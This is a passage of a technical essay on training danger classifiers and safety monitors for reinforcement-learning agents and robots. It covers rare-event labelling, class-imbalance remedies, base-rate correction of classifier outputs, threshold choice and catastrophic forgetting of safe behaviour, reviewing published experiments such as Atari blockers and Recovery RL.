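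This calculation assumes that falls are independent. An agent in training is likely to repeat its current mistake until it unlearns it, so 50 falls in a row may cover fewer kinds of fall than the calculation suggests. Balanced batches don't help, because they only repeat examples the agent already has.

The blocker experiments include an example of each. Pong had only one kind of catastrophe, and the blocker stopped every attempt by several agents that had played no part in its training, including one that Saunders and colleagues had earlier rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote, the agent found a way to die at the very top of the screen. That position looked unlike the others in the game, and an early version of the blocker failed to prevent these deaths.

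Even when the data include a kind of danger, the classifier can learn to predict it from the wrong features. *GAFT* (2026) deals with vehicles that hit obstacles or get stuck on them in rough terrain. A log may be harmless or hazardous depending on how it lies, the ground around it and what the vehicle can climb. The label records that the vehicle got stuck, but not which part of the image shows the cause. With few such events to learn from, a classifier can rely on texture, lighting or background instead. If the only three logs that trapped the vehicle lay in shade, the classifier could learn to associate shade with danger. Giving these rare examples more weight would strengthen that association as much as the one between logs and danger.

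### Ways to collect more

The easiest source of danger examples is failures that have already happened. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, found that most datasets are heavily skewed towards successful demonstrations, and that their makers frequently discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely. The survey recommends keeping these failures and recording when each began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered. This would preserve many examples, but only of accidents that robots have already had.

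Weaker agents have accidents far more often. In Pong, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about 600 times as often per observation as the trained one. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that they run into many catastrophes early.

The drawback is that a beginner's accidents differ from those of a more skilled agent. All the catastrophes in the three Atari experiments could happen at the start of the game. Saunders and colleagues say the human labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the person had needed to watch until the Road Runner agent reached the second level. A weak agent that never gets past the first level provides no examples from the second, however often it dies. The labels also reflect the beginner's lack of skill.

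Designers can also cause accidents on purpose before the agent starts to learn its task. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) did this in *Recovery RL* to train a safety critic and a recovery policy that takes over when the critic's estimate of the danger is too high. In navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a robot has to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close.

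This produced a much higher share of violations than a competent agent would. The lifting task had 363 violating states in 20,000 recorded steps, and a maze that the agent saw only through camera images had 3,466 in 20,000. When Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped this preparation in the lifting task, the system performed much worse. Turning off the later updates from the agent's own experience did far less harm. The system also worked well with just 1,000 of the recorded steps, but performed significantly worse with fewer. At the lifting task's violation rate, 1,000 steps would contain about 18 violations.

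The results on a physical robot were less reassuring. A surgical robot arm had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, and its safety critic had trained on 6,000 steps that included 649 violating states. The robot had far fewer collisions than with the two comparison methods, but before each collision, the critic had failed to activate the recovery policy. In the lifting task, by contrast, the recovery policy was already in control in over 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger even though the robot could not escape it.

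These figures leave out the collisions the critic helped to prevent, so they do not mean that it missed every danger. But the robot arm had more violations to learn from than the lifting task did, and its critic still had gaps, possibly because an arm driven straight into the nearest obstacle looks different from one that brushes an obstacle on its way to a target. The method also requires real violations, which are acceptable with plastic obstacles and a person standing by, but would not be for a car near pedestrians.

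**Failures in simulation.** A simulated crash harms nobody, and designers can cause as many as they like. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes. Liu and Feng describe a version for testing self-driving cars, in which a learned model makes the surrounding vehicles perform dangerous manoeuvres.

The quality of the examples depends on the simulator. Liu and Feng warn that if simulated drivers or pedestrians behave differently from real ones, developers can overestimate or underestimate how safe the car is. Many existing methods also handle only short scenes with a few moving objects, so they leave out accidents that develop more slowly. An agent rewarded for crashing may also repeat the easiest crash thousands of times, which would add only one kind of danger to the collection.

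### Sampling near the boundary

Designers can choose more carefully which states to label instead of causing more accidents. Saunders and colleagues propose that the person take a break while the agent is far from danger, or in a region where the blocker is already reliable. But an algorithm must then decide when to call the person back. That algorithm can't have a single false negative on a new kind of catastrophe, so building it is much the same problem as building the blocker.

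In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a different rule to choose which states to label, and they label them in simulation. A humanoid robot falls over if an emergency stop just cuts its power, so it needs a controller that brings it to a stable standing position. This stopping controller can also fail, for example if the robot's arm hits something during the stop. The monitor is a danger classifier that predicts from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. To label one state, Sun and colleagues have to start the simulator in that state and run the whole stop.

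They began with three runs of a task in which the robot picks up an object, carries it and puts it down. They labelled states at regular intervals and trained a first monitor. In each later round, they added three new runs, sampling densely where the current monitor tended to make large errors and sparsely elsewhere, and then retrained it. The errors came from a fixed set of labelled states that they kept for validation. They compared the result with monitors trained on evenly spaced states:

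| Sampling | Runs | Labels | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 30 | 4,332 | 73.5% | 93.2% |
| Evenly spaced | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Near the boundary | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Evenly spaced | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

With about 7,300 labels, boundary sampling recognised 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% for a similar number of evenly spaced labels. Boundary sampling came close to the result for 12,564 labels while using about 40% fewer. However, its monitor had learned from 54 runs, and the monitor with evenly spaced labels from only 30. When both had 30 runs, boundary sampling recognised fewer unsafe states, though it also used fewer labels. Much of its advantage may therefore come from spreading the labels over more runs, which would fit the point that variety matters as well as quantity.

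Danger was also common in this experiment. Between 27% and 30% of the training states in the simulation were unsafe, and boundary sampling did not raise that share. The experiment shows that designers can reduce the number of expensive labels they need, but it does not test a case where only one state in 100,000 is dangerous. If the validation set contains no examples of a particular kind of failure, the monitor's errors on that set can't direct the sampling towards that kind of failure.

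In a separate test, raising the ground friction in the simulator also reduced the share of unsafe states that a monitor recognised, from 88.8% to 74.7%. Sun and colleagues explain that on a floor with more grip, the robot's feet no longer slide a little as it stops, so it can tip over them. The monitor had not learned about this kind of fall. On data from five new runs of the physical robot, a monitor trained by boundary sampling recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but raised false alarms on 30% of safe ones. A monitor trained with a similar number of evenly spaced labels recognised 88.7% of unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 18% of safe ones.

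### When a few hundred labels are enough

Some dangers are easy to recognise from few examples. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that detect failures from the internal activity of a robot's control network. For a task at a stove, each monitor for the physical robot learned from at most 11 failures. The best one caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of failures from successes. With so few attempts, that score is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

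Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, provide stronger evidence that a small number of examples can be enough. They used stored runs from 15 simulated tasks in which robots had to stay below a speed limit or navigate around hazards. A run counted as unsafe if its violations added up to more than a set threshold. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on a small number of labelled runs, used it to select the safest-looking runs from the full collection, and then trained a policy to imitate those.

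With 50, 100, 200 and 400 labelled runs, the resulting policies stayed within the budget on 11, 12, 11 and 13 of the 15 tasks, respectively. Policies that imitated only the truly safe runs, which requires labelling every run, did so on 12 tasks, and those that imitated all the runs did so on 2. Selecting which runs to imitate therefore helped a lot, but labelling more than 50 runs added little.

Each run lasted about 1,000 steps, so 200 labelled runs gave about 200,000 labelled states. To test whether this explained the result, Haroon and Fleming kept all 200 runs but trained on only about 2,000 of their states. The share of selected runs that were unsafe rose only from 29% to 35%, and the policies were still safe on 10 tasks. They conclude that a few simple features of the state separate safe runs from unsafe ones in these tasks. They had also trained a related model on comparisons between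 short clips. In four of the five tasks with a speed limit, that model responded most strongly to the measurement that defines a violation.

This result shows that the number of danger examples a classifier needs depends on what makes a state dangerous. If speed alone does, the classifier can learn the rule from a few runs and apply it to places it has never seen. It needs more examples if the danger depends on details such as how a log lies across a path.

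The success also depended on which runs were labelled. In Swimmer, a speed-limited task, the average cost ranged from 21 to 174 across sets of labelled runs, against a budget of 20. Hopper, another speed-limited task, came within its budget only with 400 labels. Designers with only one set of labels could not have known which tasks had failed. Classification was also easier here than when guarding an agent, because the classifier averaged its scores over a whole run, where mistakes about individual states can cancel out.

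Most importantly, unsafe runs were common in these collections. Only 11% of the Hopper runs were safe, so 200 runs chosen at random for labeling would include about 178 unsafe ones. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, a sample of that size would have an 82% chance of including none.

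## Training on rare examples and reading the output

A classifier can overlook danger even when its training data contain plenty of examples. If the base rate, the share of all visited states that are danger states, is 0.001, a classifier that calls every state safe is right 99.9% of the time and never raises an alarm. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on mammography data, always predicting the common class scores 97.68%, slightly more than the 97% or so of a decision tree trained to tell the classes apart.

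A network trained on raw data can fail to raise an alarm for two reasons. It may see so few examples of danger that it never learns to recognise it, and output about 0.001 for every state. Or it may learn well, but its correct outputs may all be below the alarm threshold. If the worst states it can recognise lead to a catastrophe 20% of the time, the correct output for them is 0.2, which never triggers an alarm set at 0.5. Lowering the threshold fixes the second problem, but the first requires changing how the network is trained.

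### Equal sampling and weighted loss

The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on equal numbers of danger and safe states, as intrinsic fear does by drawing half of each batch from each class. A weighted loss keeps the batches random and multiplies the error on each danger example. At a base rate of 0.001, a weight of 999 gives the two classes equal total weight. Saunders and colleagues reweighted their examples to balance the classes when they trained the blockers for Space Invaders and Road Runner.

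Weighting danger examples more heavily and sampling both classes equally push the network in the same direction on average, but individual batches differ. With weighted random batches at a base rate of 0.00001, a danger example appears only occasionally, and then counts 99,999 times as much as each safe example. Equal sampling avoids these sudden large updates but repeats the same few danger examples. With 120 danger states and batches of 400, each danger state appears more than once per batch on average, and the network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

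SMOTE, a widely used method from 2002, makes new examples instead of repeating old ones. It takes a rare example and one of its five nearest rare neighbours, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. In Adventure Seeker, the game with the one-dimensional hill, a point between danger states at 0.97 and 0.99 is also dangerous. But if the data contained only one danger state at each end of the hill, SMOTE could place a new danger example halfway between them, in one of the safest places in the game.

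Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learning methods. SMOTE improved the G-mean, which combines the shares of rare and common examples classified correctly, in 83.5% of the comparisons. It improved the ranking, measured by how often a rare example scores higher than a common one, in only 49.7%. With two strong learning methods, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a better G-mean than SMOTE did. Resampling mostly made the classifiers more likely to label an example as rare, which lowering the threshold also does. The datasets were all tables of features, so the result may not apply to networks that learn from camera images.

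Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) report a related result for neural networks in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained one network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays with a loss that weighted pneumonia cases 99 to 1, and another with an unweighted loss, adjusting its predictions afterwards to reflect the same weighting. The second network did better in every run and at every stage of training, even when they scored both networks by the weighted loss.

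Their explanation is that the weights inflate the predictions, so the network gains less from further learning. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.96 for a case with a 20% risk and 0.99 for one with a 50% risk, so the network gains little by learning to tell these cases apart.

When the dataset is fixed and contains a fair number of danger states, these results are a reason to try ordinary training with an adjusted threshold first. They are weaker evidence against equal sampling for an agent that learns as it goes, because without equal sampling nearly all of its classifier's small training batches would contain no danger states.

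### Enriching the data in stages

Another approach is to remove the obviously safe states first and train on what remains. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a simulated moon lander. Its training data contained about 12,600 safe states for each danger state.

Bai and colleagues first trained a network on pairs of one danger state and one safe state, teaching it to score the danger state higher. They then discarded the low-scoring states, which removed 95.02% of the safe states and left about 630 for each danger state. They trained a second network on all the danger states and the remaining safe states. It had two branches, one trained on balanced batches and the other on random batches, because they believed that balancing alone would harm the features the network learns. Finally, they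 fine-tuned the second network's last layers by Q-learning, using only the episodes that ended in a catastrophe and giving a reward of 1 for the catastrophe.

The finished classifier recognised 99.18% of danger states and 99.06% of safe ones, up from 99.13% and 98.41% after the second stage, so the last stage mainly reduced false alarms. On a simulated two-legged walker, where safe states outnumbered danger states 15,600 to 1, the method recognised only 93.09% of danger states and 91.66% of safe ones.

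### Relabelling near misses

In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) change some labels from safe to unsafe, without adding or removing examples. Their main dataset comes from 1,498 simulated drone flights, cut into windows of 25 time points. A window counts as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The training data have 76 safe windows for each unsafe one.

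A first network learns from experts' annotations to score how erratic the drone's flight is, for example how abruptly its heading changes. Ayotunde and colleagues then compute how far each safe window's score lies above the average for safe windows, measured in standard deviations and written z. The probability of changing the label to unsafe is:

flip probability = max(tanh(z − 3), 0)

A window with z of 3 or less keeps its label. The probability that the label changes is 46% at z = 3.5 and 76% at z = 4. This step changed the labels of about 1,450 windows and raised the unsafe share from about 1.3% to 3.4%. The danger classifier, a second network, then trained on the new labels. The test data kept their original labels.

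Recall, the share of real danger states that the classifier flags, rose from 0.498 to 0.814. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.873 to 0.792. With the same network, SMOTE reached a recall of 0.581 and a precision of 0.559. The ranking also improved, so the new labels did more than make the classifier raise alarms more often. The comparison is weak evidence about weighted losses, though, because tuning had left the weights in that baseline at about 1 to 1.

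The method probably works because it selects near misses. The relabelled windows came within 1.90 metres of an obstacle on average, compared with 10.93 metres for the other safe windows. Labelling every window that comes within 2 metres of an obstacle as unsafe might achieve much of the same gain, but Ayotunde and colleagues did not compare their method with that simpler rule. In their second dataset, from a four-legged robot that gets stuck in a forest, recall rose from 0.674 to 0.776 and precision from 0.370 to 0.408. The test data there had only 22 unsafe windows, so these figures are uncertain.

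### From the output to a probability

Equal sampling changes what the classifier's output means. Take a particular posture of a walking robot. Let d be the share of danger states that show this posture, and s the share of safe states that show it. In batches that are half danger and half safe, the output for the posture settles at:

q = d / (d + s)

Among the states that the agent actually visits, danger states make up only a share π, the base rate. The true probability of danger is therefore:

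p = dπ / (dπ + s(1 − π))

Dividing the top and bottom by d + s turns d into q and s into 1 − q:

p = qπ / (qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π))

Suppose the robot visits a million states at a base rate of 0.001, so 1,000 are dangerous and 999,000 are safe. If 1% of each group shows the posture, the classifier's output is 0.5. But the posture occurs in 10 dangerous states and 9,990 safe ones, so the true probability of danger is 0.001. If the posture is nine times as common among dangerous states, the output is 0.9 and the true probability is about 0.009.

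| Output after equal sampling | True probability at a base rate of 0.001 | True probability at a base rate of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 1% |

The formula is a special case of a standard correction for any change in class shares, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives from Bayes' theorem. The correction multiplies each class's predicted probability by its real share divided by its share in training, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

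The correction magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. At a base rate of 0.001, it turns an output of 0.99 into a 9% chance of danger and an output of 0.999 into a 50% chance. A network trained on only 120 examples of danger states is unlikely to be accurate enough to separate the two.

The correction also assumes that the danger and safe states in training each look like those the agent meets. SMOTE breaks this assumption because its invented examples change what danger looks like in the training data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction worked when examples were discarded at random but not after SMOTE. Another option is to set aside some real data with the natural base rate and fit a curve from the classifier's outputs to the observed frequencies. This reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after SMOTE from 0.061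 to 0.021. But the data set aside must include danger states, and there may be few to spare.

The distortion is largest when danger is rarest. In a dataset with 70 common examples for each rare one, Liu discarded common examples until the classes were equal, and the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this to the fact that only about 50 examples were left, because a control set of the same size gave nearly the same gap. But that control set was also balanced, so it can't separate the effect of too little data from that of the changed base rate.

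### When the distortion matters

The correction never changes the order of the outputs, so an agent that only has to pick the least dangerous of several actions doesn't need it. Designers don't need it either when they send the riskiest states to a person for labelling, or find a threshold by trial on real outcomes. The correction matters when someone reads the output as a probability. A rule such as "block any action with a risk above 5%" would block far too many actions if it used the uncorrected output of balanced training. Two uncorrected classifiers also can't share a threshold if their base rates differ, as when one monitors a car on motorways and the other monitors a car in car parks.

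Lipton and colleagues set a penalty by multiplying the classifier's output by a fear factor. They call the output a probability but describe no correction for the base rate. With a fear factor of 40 and a base rate of 0.001, an output of 0.5 gives a penalty of 20 for a risk of 0.1%, as if a catastrophe took away 20,000 units of reward. An output of 0.999 gives a penalty of about 40 for a risk of 50%, as if a catastrophe took away 80 units. Adjusting the fear factor can't remove this discrepancy, because it scales both penalties equally.

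The distorted penalty may still be better for training. After correction, an output of 0.9 would give a penalty of only 0.36, and the agent would get almost no warning until it was in serious danger. But designers who use the raw output should treat the fear factor as a setting to tune, since it doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Choosing a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the basic rule for decisions with unequal costs, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. If correct predictions cost nothing, the classifier should raise an alarm when:

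p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the true probability of danger is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.001, that corresponds to an output of about 0.5 after equal sampling. The usual threshold of 0.5 therefore works here, but only because the 1,000-to-1 ratio happens to match the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

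As the agent improves, the match disappears. If the base rate falls to 0.00001, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%. Designers who leave the threshold at 0.5 are then treating a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. They may want that much caution, but they should choose it deliberately.

Saunders and colleagues set their threshold without estimating costs. They wanted no false negatives, so they suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn its task. This finds roughly the most cautious threshold that still lets the agent learn, but it doesn't measure how many catastrophes the blocker will still miss at that threshold.

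A low base rate can make even an accurate classifier produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of danger states and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million states at a base rate of 0.001, it flags 990 of the 1,000 danger states and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Its precision is 990 / 10,980, or 9%. At a base rate of 0.00001, it flags about 10 danger states and 10,000 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

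The classifier is equally good at recognising danger in both cases. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, ten false alarms for each danger caught are well worth accepting. At the lower base rate there are about 1,010 false alarms for each danger caught, so the alarms do slightly more harm than they prevent. For half its alarms to be real at that rate, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only about one safe state in 100,000.

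A filter with a 1% false alarm rate also interrupts the agent often. A walking robot that makes 50 decisions a second would be interrupted once every two seconds on average.

At the class ratios in their training data, two published classifiers would be less precise than their results suggest. Bai and colleagues aimed for both high precision and high recall, and their moon lander classifier recognised over 99% of each class. But if the remaining 0.94% of safe states all raised alarms, there would be about 118 false alarms for each danger state at the training ratio, and precision would be below 1%. The drone classifier of Ayotunde and colleagues had a precision of 0.792 on test data with 13 safe windows for each unsafe one. With the same error rates at the training ratio of 76 to 1, its precision would be about 0.4.

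### A few wrong labels

When danger examples are scarce, a few labelling mistakes can spoil much of the danger class. Suppose 120 of 20,000 frames show danger, and the person mislabels 0.5% of the safe frames as dangerous. This adds about 100 false danger examples, so nearly half of the danger class is wrong even though 99.5% of the labels are right. Equal sampling makes this worse because it repeats the false examples as often as the real ones. The opposite mistake, labelling a danger frame as safe, is hard to notice among thousands of safe frames, but it may remove one of the few examples of a particular kind of danger.

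Saunders and colleagues' early blocker for Road Runner failed late in training. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000, compared with one per 200 for an agent with no blocker.

Twenty minutes is 0.06 seconds per frame, so they could hardly have studied every image. According to their appendix, they reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the blocker disagreed with the human label. They do not say how many labels they changed or in which direction, and they did not retrain a blocker on the uncorrected labels for comparison. Part of the improvement may be luck, since the first agent happened to find a gap in its blocker and the later agent may not have searched in the same place.

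When a danger classifier performs badly, checking where its output disagrees with the labels is still a quick first step, because a person only has to review a small part of the data. This check can't find every mistake, because if the person has mislabelled the same kind of danger every time, the network can learn the mistake and its output will match the wrong label.

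## How an agent that avoids danger comes to forget it

An agent can avoid a danger for millions of steps and then return to it. Either of two networks may be responsible. The policy can forget that an action is bad, so the agent starts choosing it again, or the danger classifier can forget how to recognize danger and stop flagging it. Both are catastrophic forgetting, but they have different consequences, and nearly all the experiments measured forgetting in the policy.

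Suppose the player in Adventure Seeker, a game set on a hill with a drop at the top, has learned to turn back at 0.92. If the policy forgets this but the classifier doesn't forget the danger, the player starts to climb higher, and the classifier's output rises when the player reaches about 0.96. Under intrinsic fear, these steps carry a large penalty, so the agent can relearn where to turn before it falls. A blocker would instead stop the player from taking the dangerous step.

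If the classifier has forgotten the danger but the policy hasn't yet changed, the agent still turns back at 0.92 and has no accidents. The forgetting matters only when the policy drifts too, because the agent then gets no warning before it falls.

### How danger drops out of the training data

Saunders and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on Space Invaders with a replay buffer of one million steps and batches of 32. Suppose an agent with these settings has a catastrophe every 1,000 steps early in training, and the last five states before each one count as danger states. The full buffer then holds 1,000 catastrophes and 5,000 danger states. One stored step in 200 is a danger state, so on average a batch contains one about every six updates.

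If the agent improves to one catastrophe every million steps, the buffer holds about five danger states, and a batch contains one roughly every 6,250 updates. Between those batches, the network changes the same weights thousands of times to fit other states. Catastrophes also arrive irregularly. If they occur at random at this average rate, the buffer contains no danger states about 37% of the time.

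The catastrophe itself is even rarer. In ordinary Q-learning, only the final step of an episode directly records the loss of all later reward. For the four steps before it, the training target relies on the network's own estimate for the next state. With one catastrophe in the buffer, a batch includes that final step about once every 31,250 updates.

A buffer that never discards anything only slows the decline in the share of danger examples. Lipton and colleagues point out that states the policy no longer visits become a tiny share of the training data even if the agent samples evenly from its whole history. If an agent meets 5,000 danger states in its first million steps and none afterwards, they make up one step in 20,000 after 100 million steps. With batches of 32, a danger state then appears about once every 625 updates, and the interval keeps growing.

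Some evidence suggests that buffer size matters even when the task stays the same. *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic* (2019) compared buffers of 100,000 to one million steps on simulated walking robots. On two of the robots, agents with the smallest buffer learned fastest for the first 750,000 steps, but then they stalled and agents with larger buffers overtook them. The paper suggests that the network forgets how to act in states that have left the buffer. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment measured reward, not what the agents did when they returned to those states.

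### The failures in Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues built Adventure Seeker to demonstrate this kind of forgetting. An ordinary DQN quickly learned a good policy and avoided the drop. With further training, its policy collapsed to moving right wherever the player stood. Under that policy, a player who starts in the middle of the hill falls after about 50 steps.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward. Moving right is the best choice over most of the hill, and only experience from a narrow strip near the top shows otherwise. When that experience becomes rare in the batches, a network with shared weights can generalize from the rest of the hill and choose to move right at the edge too. The falls that follow put new danger states into the buffer, and the agent can learn to avoid the drop again. Lipton and colleagues report that the agent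 dies periodically, as we would expect from this cycle.

In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, the ordinary DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn, even though a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

Forgetting could produce such a steady rate. Suppose the agent avoids catastrophes only while its million-step buffer holds at least 50 of them. When the number falls below 50, the agent forgets and fails more often, which adds catastrophes to the buffer. When the number rises above 50 again, it fails less often. Its failure rate then settles at around one per 20,000 steps, and more of the same training does not lower it. Cart-Pole also has four kinds of catastrophe, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can leave either edge of the screen. The buffer may therefore hold many examples of one kind, such as falls to the left, and few of another.

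If the only problem were that catastrophes are rare in the training batches, training the DQN on them more often should have helped, but Lipton and colleagues found that it did not. Perhaps the agent also needs frequent practice on the states leading up to a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues also acknowledge that Q-learning with neural networks can oscillate for other reasons. They inferred forgetting from recurring failures and did not track the network's estimates for dangerous states as those states became rare.

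### Turning learning off in Pong

Saunders and colleagues tested the explanation more directly, to find out why a Pong agent with a penalty but no blocker kept moving its paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score the agents achieved, so entering the zone could never gain an agent more points than it lost.

There were two likely explanations. The agent chooses actions at random according to probabilities its network assigns, so it might occasionally pick a terrible one by chance. Or continued training might be changing the probabilities themselves. This type of agent, called A3C, has no replay buffer and updates its network every 20 steps from recent experience, so a catastrophe drops out of its training data almost at once.

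To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had learned Pong under a blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe. They measured this with learning on and off, and with the agent either drawing its actions at random or always taking the most probable one:

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
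| On | Random draw | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| On | Most probable action | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Off | Random draw | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | Most probable action | 0 | 0 |

When the agent chose its actions by random draw with learning on, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 83 episodes. With learning off, the rate fell to about once every 333 episodes, so the random draws alone account for roughly a quarter of the attempts. When the agent always took the most probable action, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 13 episodes with learning on and never with learning off.

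If unlucky draws were the main cause, removing them should have reduced the attempts, but the attempts became more than six times as frequent, at a rate of 0.079. Saunders and colleagues do not explain the increase. One possibility is that an agent that draws its actions at random makes occasional mistakes, and the penalties keep it trained to avoid the danger. An agent that always takes the most probable action gets no such penalties until the catastrophic action ranks first, and then it takes that action every time.

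Saunders and colleagues also found that the probability the network assigned to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 after the agent had mastered the game. The agent's score did not reflect these changes, because ordinary Pong does not require the agent to stay away from the bottom of the screen.

The test shows that ongoing updates cause most of the attempts, which is strong evidence against bad luck as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence that a shortage of danger examples is to blame, because turning learning off stops every kind of change, including random fluctuations from noisy updates. A more specific test would leave learning on and keep training the agent on old catastrophes. The result with learning off also depends on when learning stops, since an agent frozen while the probability was 0.3 would keep attempting catastrophes.

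The penalised agents in the other two games are less informative. In Space Invaders, the learning method capped every reward and penalty at a size of 1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could not outweigh the points available in the rest of the game. An agent might have kept causing catastrophes without forgetting anything.

All of these figures describe the policy. Saunders and colleagues trained the blocker once and then left it unchanged, so it could neither forget nor learn about new dangers.

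### Further training on a new task

In Pong and Adventure Seeker, the danger stays where it is and the agent stops visiting it. An agent can also forget because its designers move it to another task. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, measured this in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4-by-4 grid of ice without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones. The agents first learned to act safely in one layout, then trained on a second with the holes or apples in different places. Anisimov and colleagues then retested them on the first layout and averaged the results over ten training runs.

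They used two measures of safety. The first is the share of safety-critical states (those where at least one action is unsafe) in which the agent would choose a safe action. The second is the share of episodes the agent completes without doing anything unsafe. Both were 100% before the second round of training.

| Game | Training on the second layout | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes on the first layout |
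|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% |
| Frozen Lake | Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | Penalty for changing important weights | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

The two measures can give very different results. In Frozen Lake, the agent chose safely in 88% of critical states after unrestricted training, but one wrong choice on its usual route ruined 90% of its episodes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent also forgot the safe choice in some states, but it happened not to visit them, so counting accidents alone would not have revealed the forgetting.

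This experiment doesn't isolate neglect as a cause of forgetting. On the second layout, a square that used to be a hole may be safe ice on the way to the goal, so the new task can reward a move that was fatal before. The agent's input lets it tell the two layouts apart, so in principle one network could store the right behaviour for both. But training that works against the old behaviour is a harsher test than Adventure Seeker, where the old lesson remains true and the agent just stops practising it.

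SafeAdapt prevents this loss by limiting how far each weight in the policy network can move. It starts from a list of every safety-critical state and the safe actions in each. It then computes a range around each weight's original value, such that any combination of weights within these ranges is guaranteed to give a safe action in every listed state. If an update during later training pushes a weight outside its range, SafeAdapt sets it back to the nearest limit.

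The method checks a whole region of weights at once by computing the lowest total probability that any network in the region could give to the safe actions in a state. This total must exceed M / (1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With M = 3, the safe actions together need a probability above 0.75. At most three actions share it, so at least one of them has more than 0.25. All the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25, so the agent's most probable action is safe.

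The certificate guarantees that the agent will never choose an unsafe action on the original task, at any point during the later training. This is a much stronger result than a good test score, but it depends on several conditions:

- There is a finite number of states and actions, and the designers can tell which actions are unsafe in each state.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
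- The original policy already passes the probability test in all these states.
- The agent always takes its most probable action, with no random exploration.

It does not guarantee safety on the new task, or that any policy within the permitted ranges will perform well there. On the 4-by-4 lake, the restricted agent reached the goal on the second layout every time. On an 8-by-8 lake, its performance on the second layout dropped modestly.

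Adventure Seeker would fail these conditions. Its positions form a continuous range, and because its random noise has no upper limit, every move from every position has a tiny chance of ending in a fall. SafeAdapt counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, so no action in the game would count as safe. Designers who can list every unsafe action also have little need for a danger classifier. They could use a classifier to produce the list, but the guarantee would then cover only the dangers the classifier recognised.

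Other recent work finds that agents lose earlier behaviour when conditions change, even if they trained with methods designed for safety. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) reports that an agent trained with a standard safe learning method forgot more than one trained with a method that protects old weights. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found the same trade-off across several methods. The safe methods caused fewer violations but forgot more than the methods designed to prevent forgetting. This fits the idea that an agent which avoids danger gets less practice in avoiding it, but doesn't establish it, because the comparison methods' protection against forgetting could alone explain the difference.

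Language models' safety training can also wear off during later fine-tuning, and here too the network at risk of forgetting is the one that acts. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on other data and tracked their safety scores as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions.

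### Prevention also removes labels

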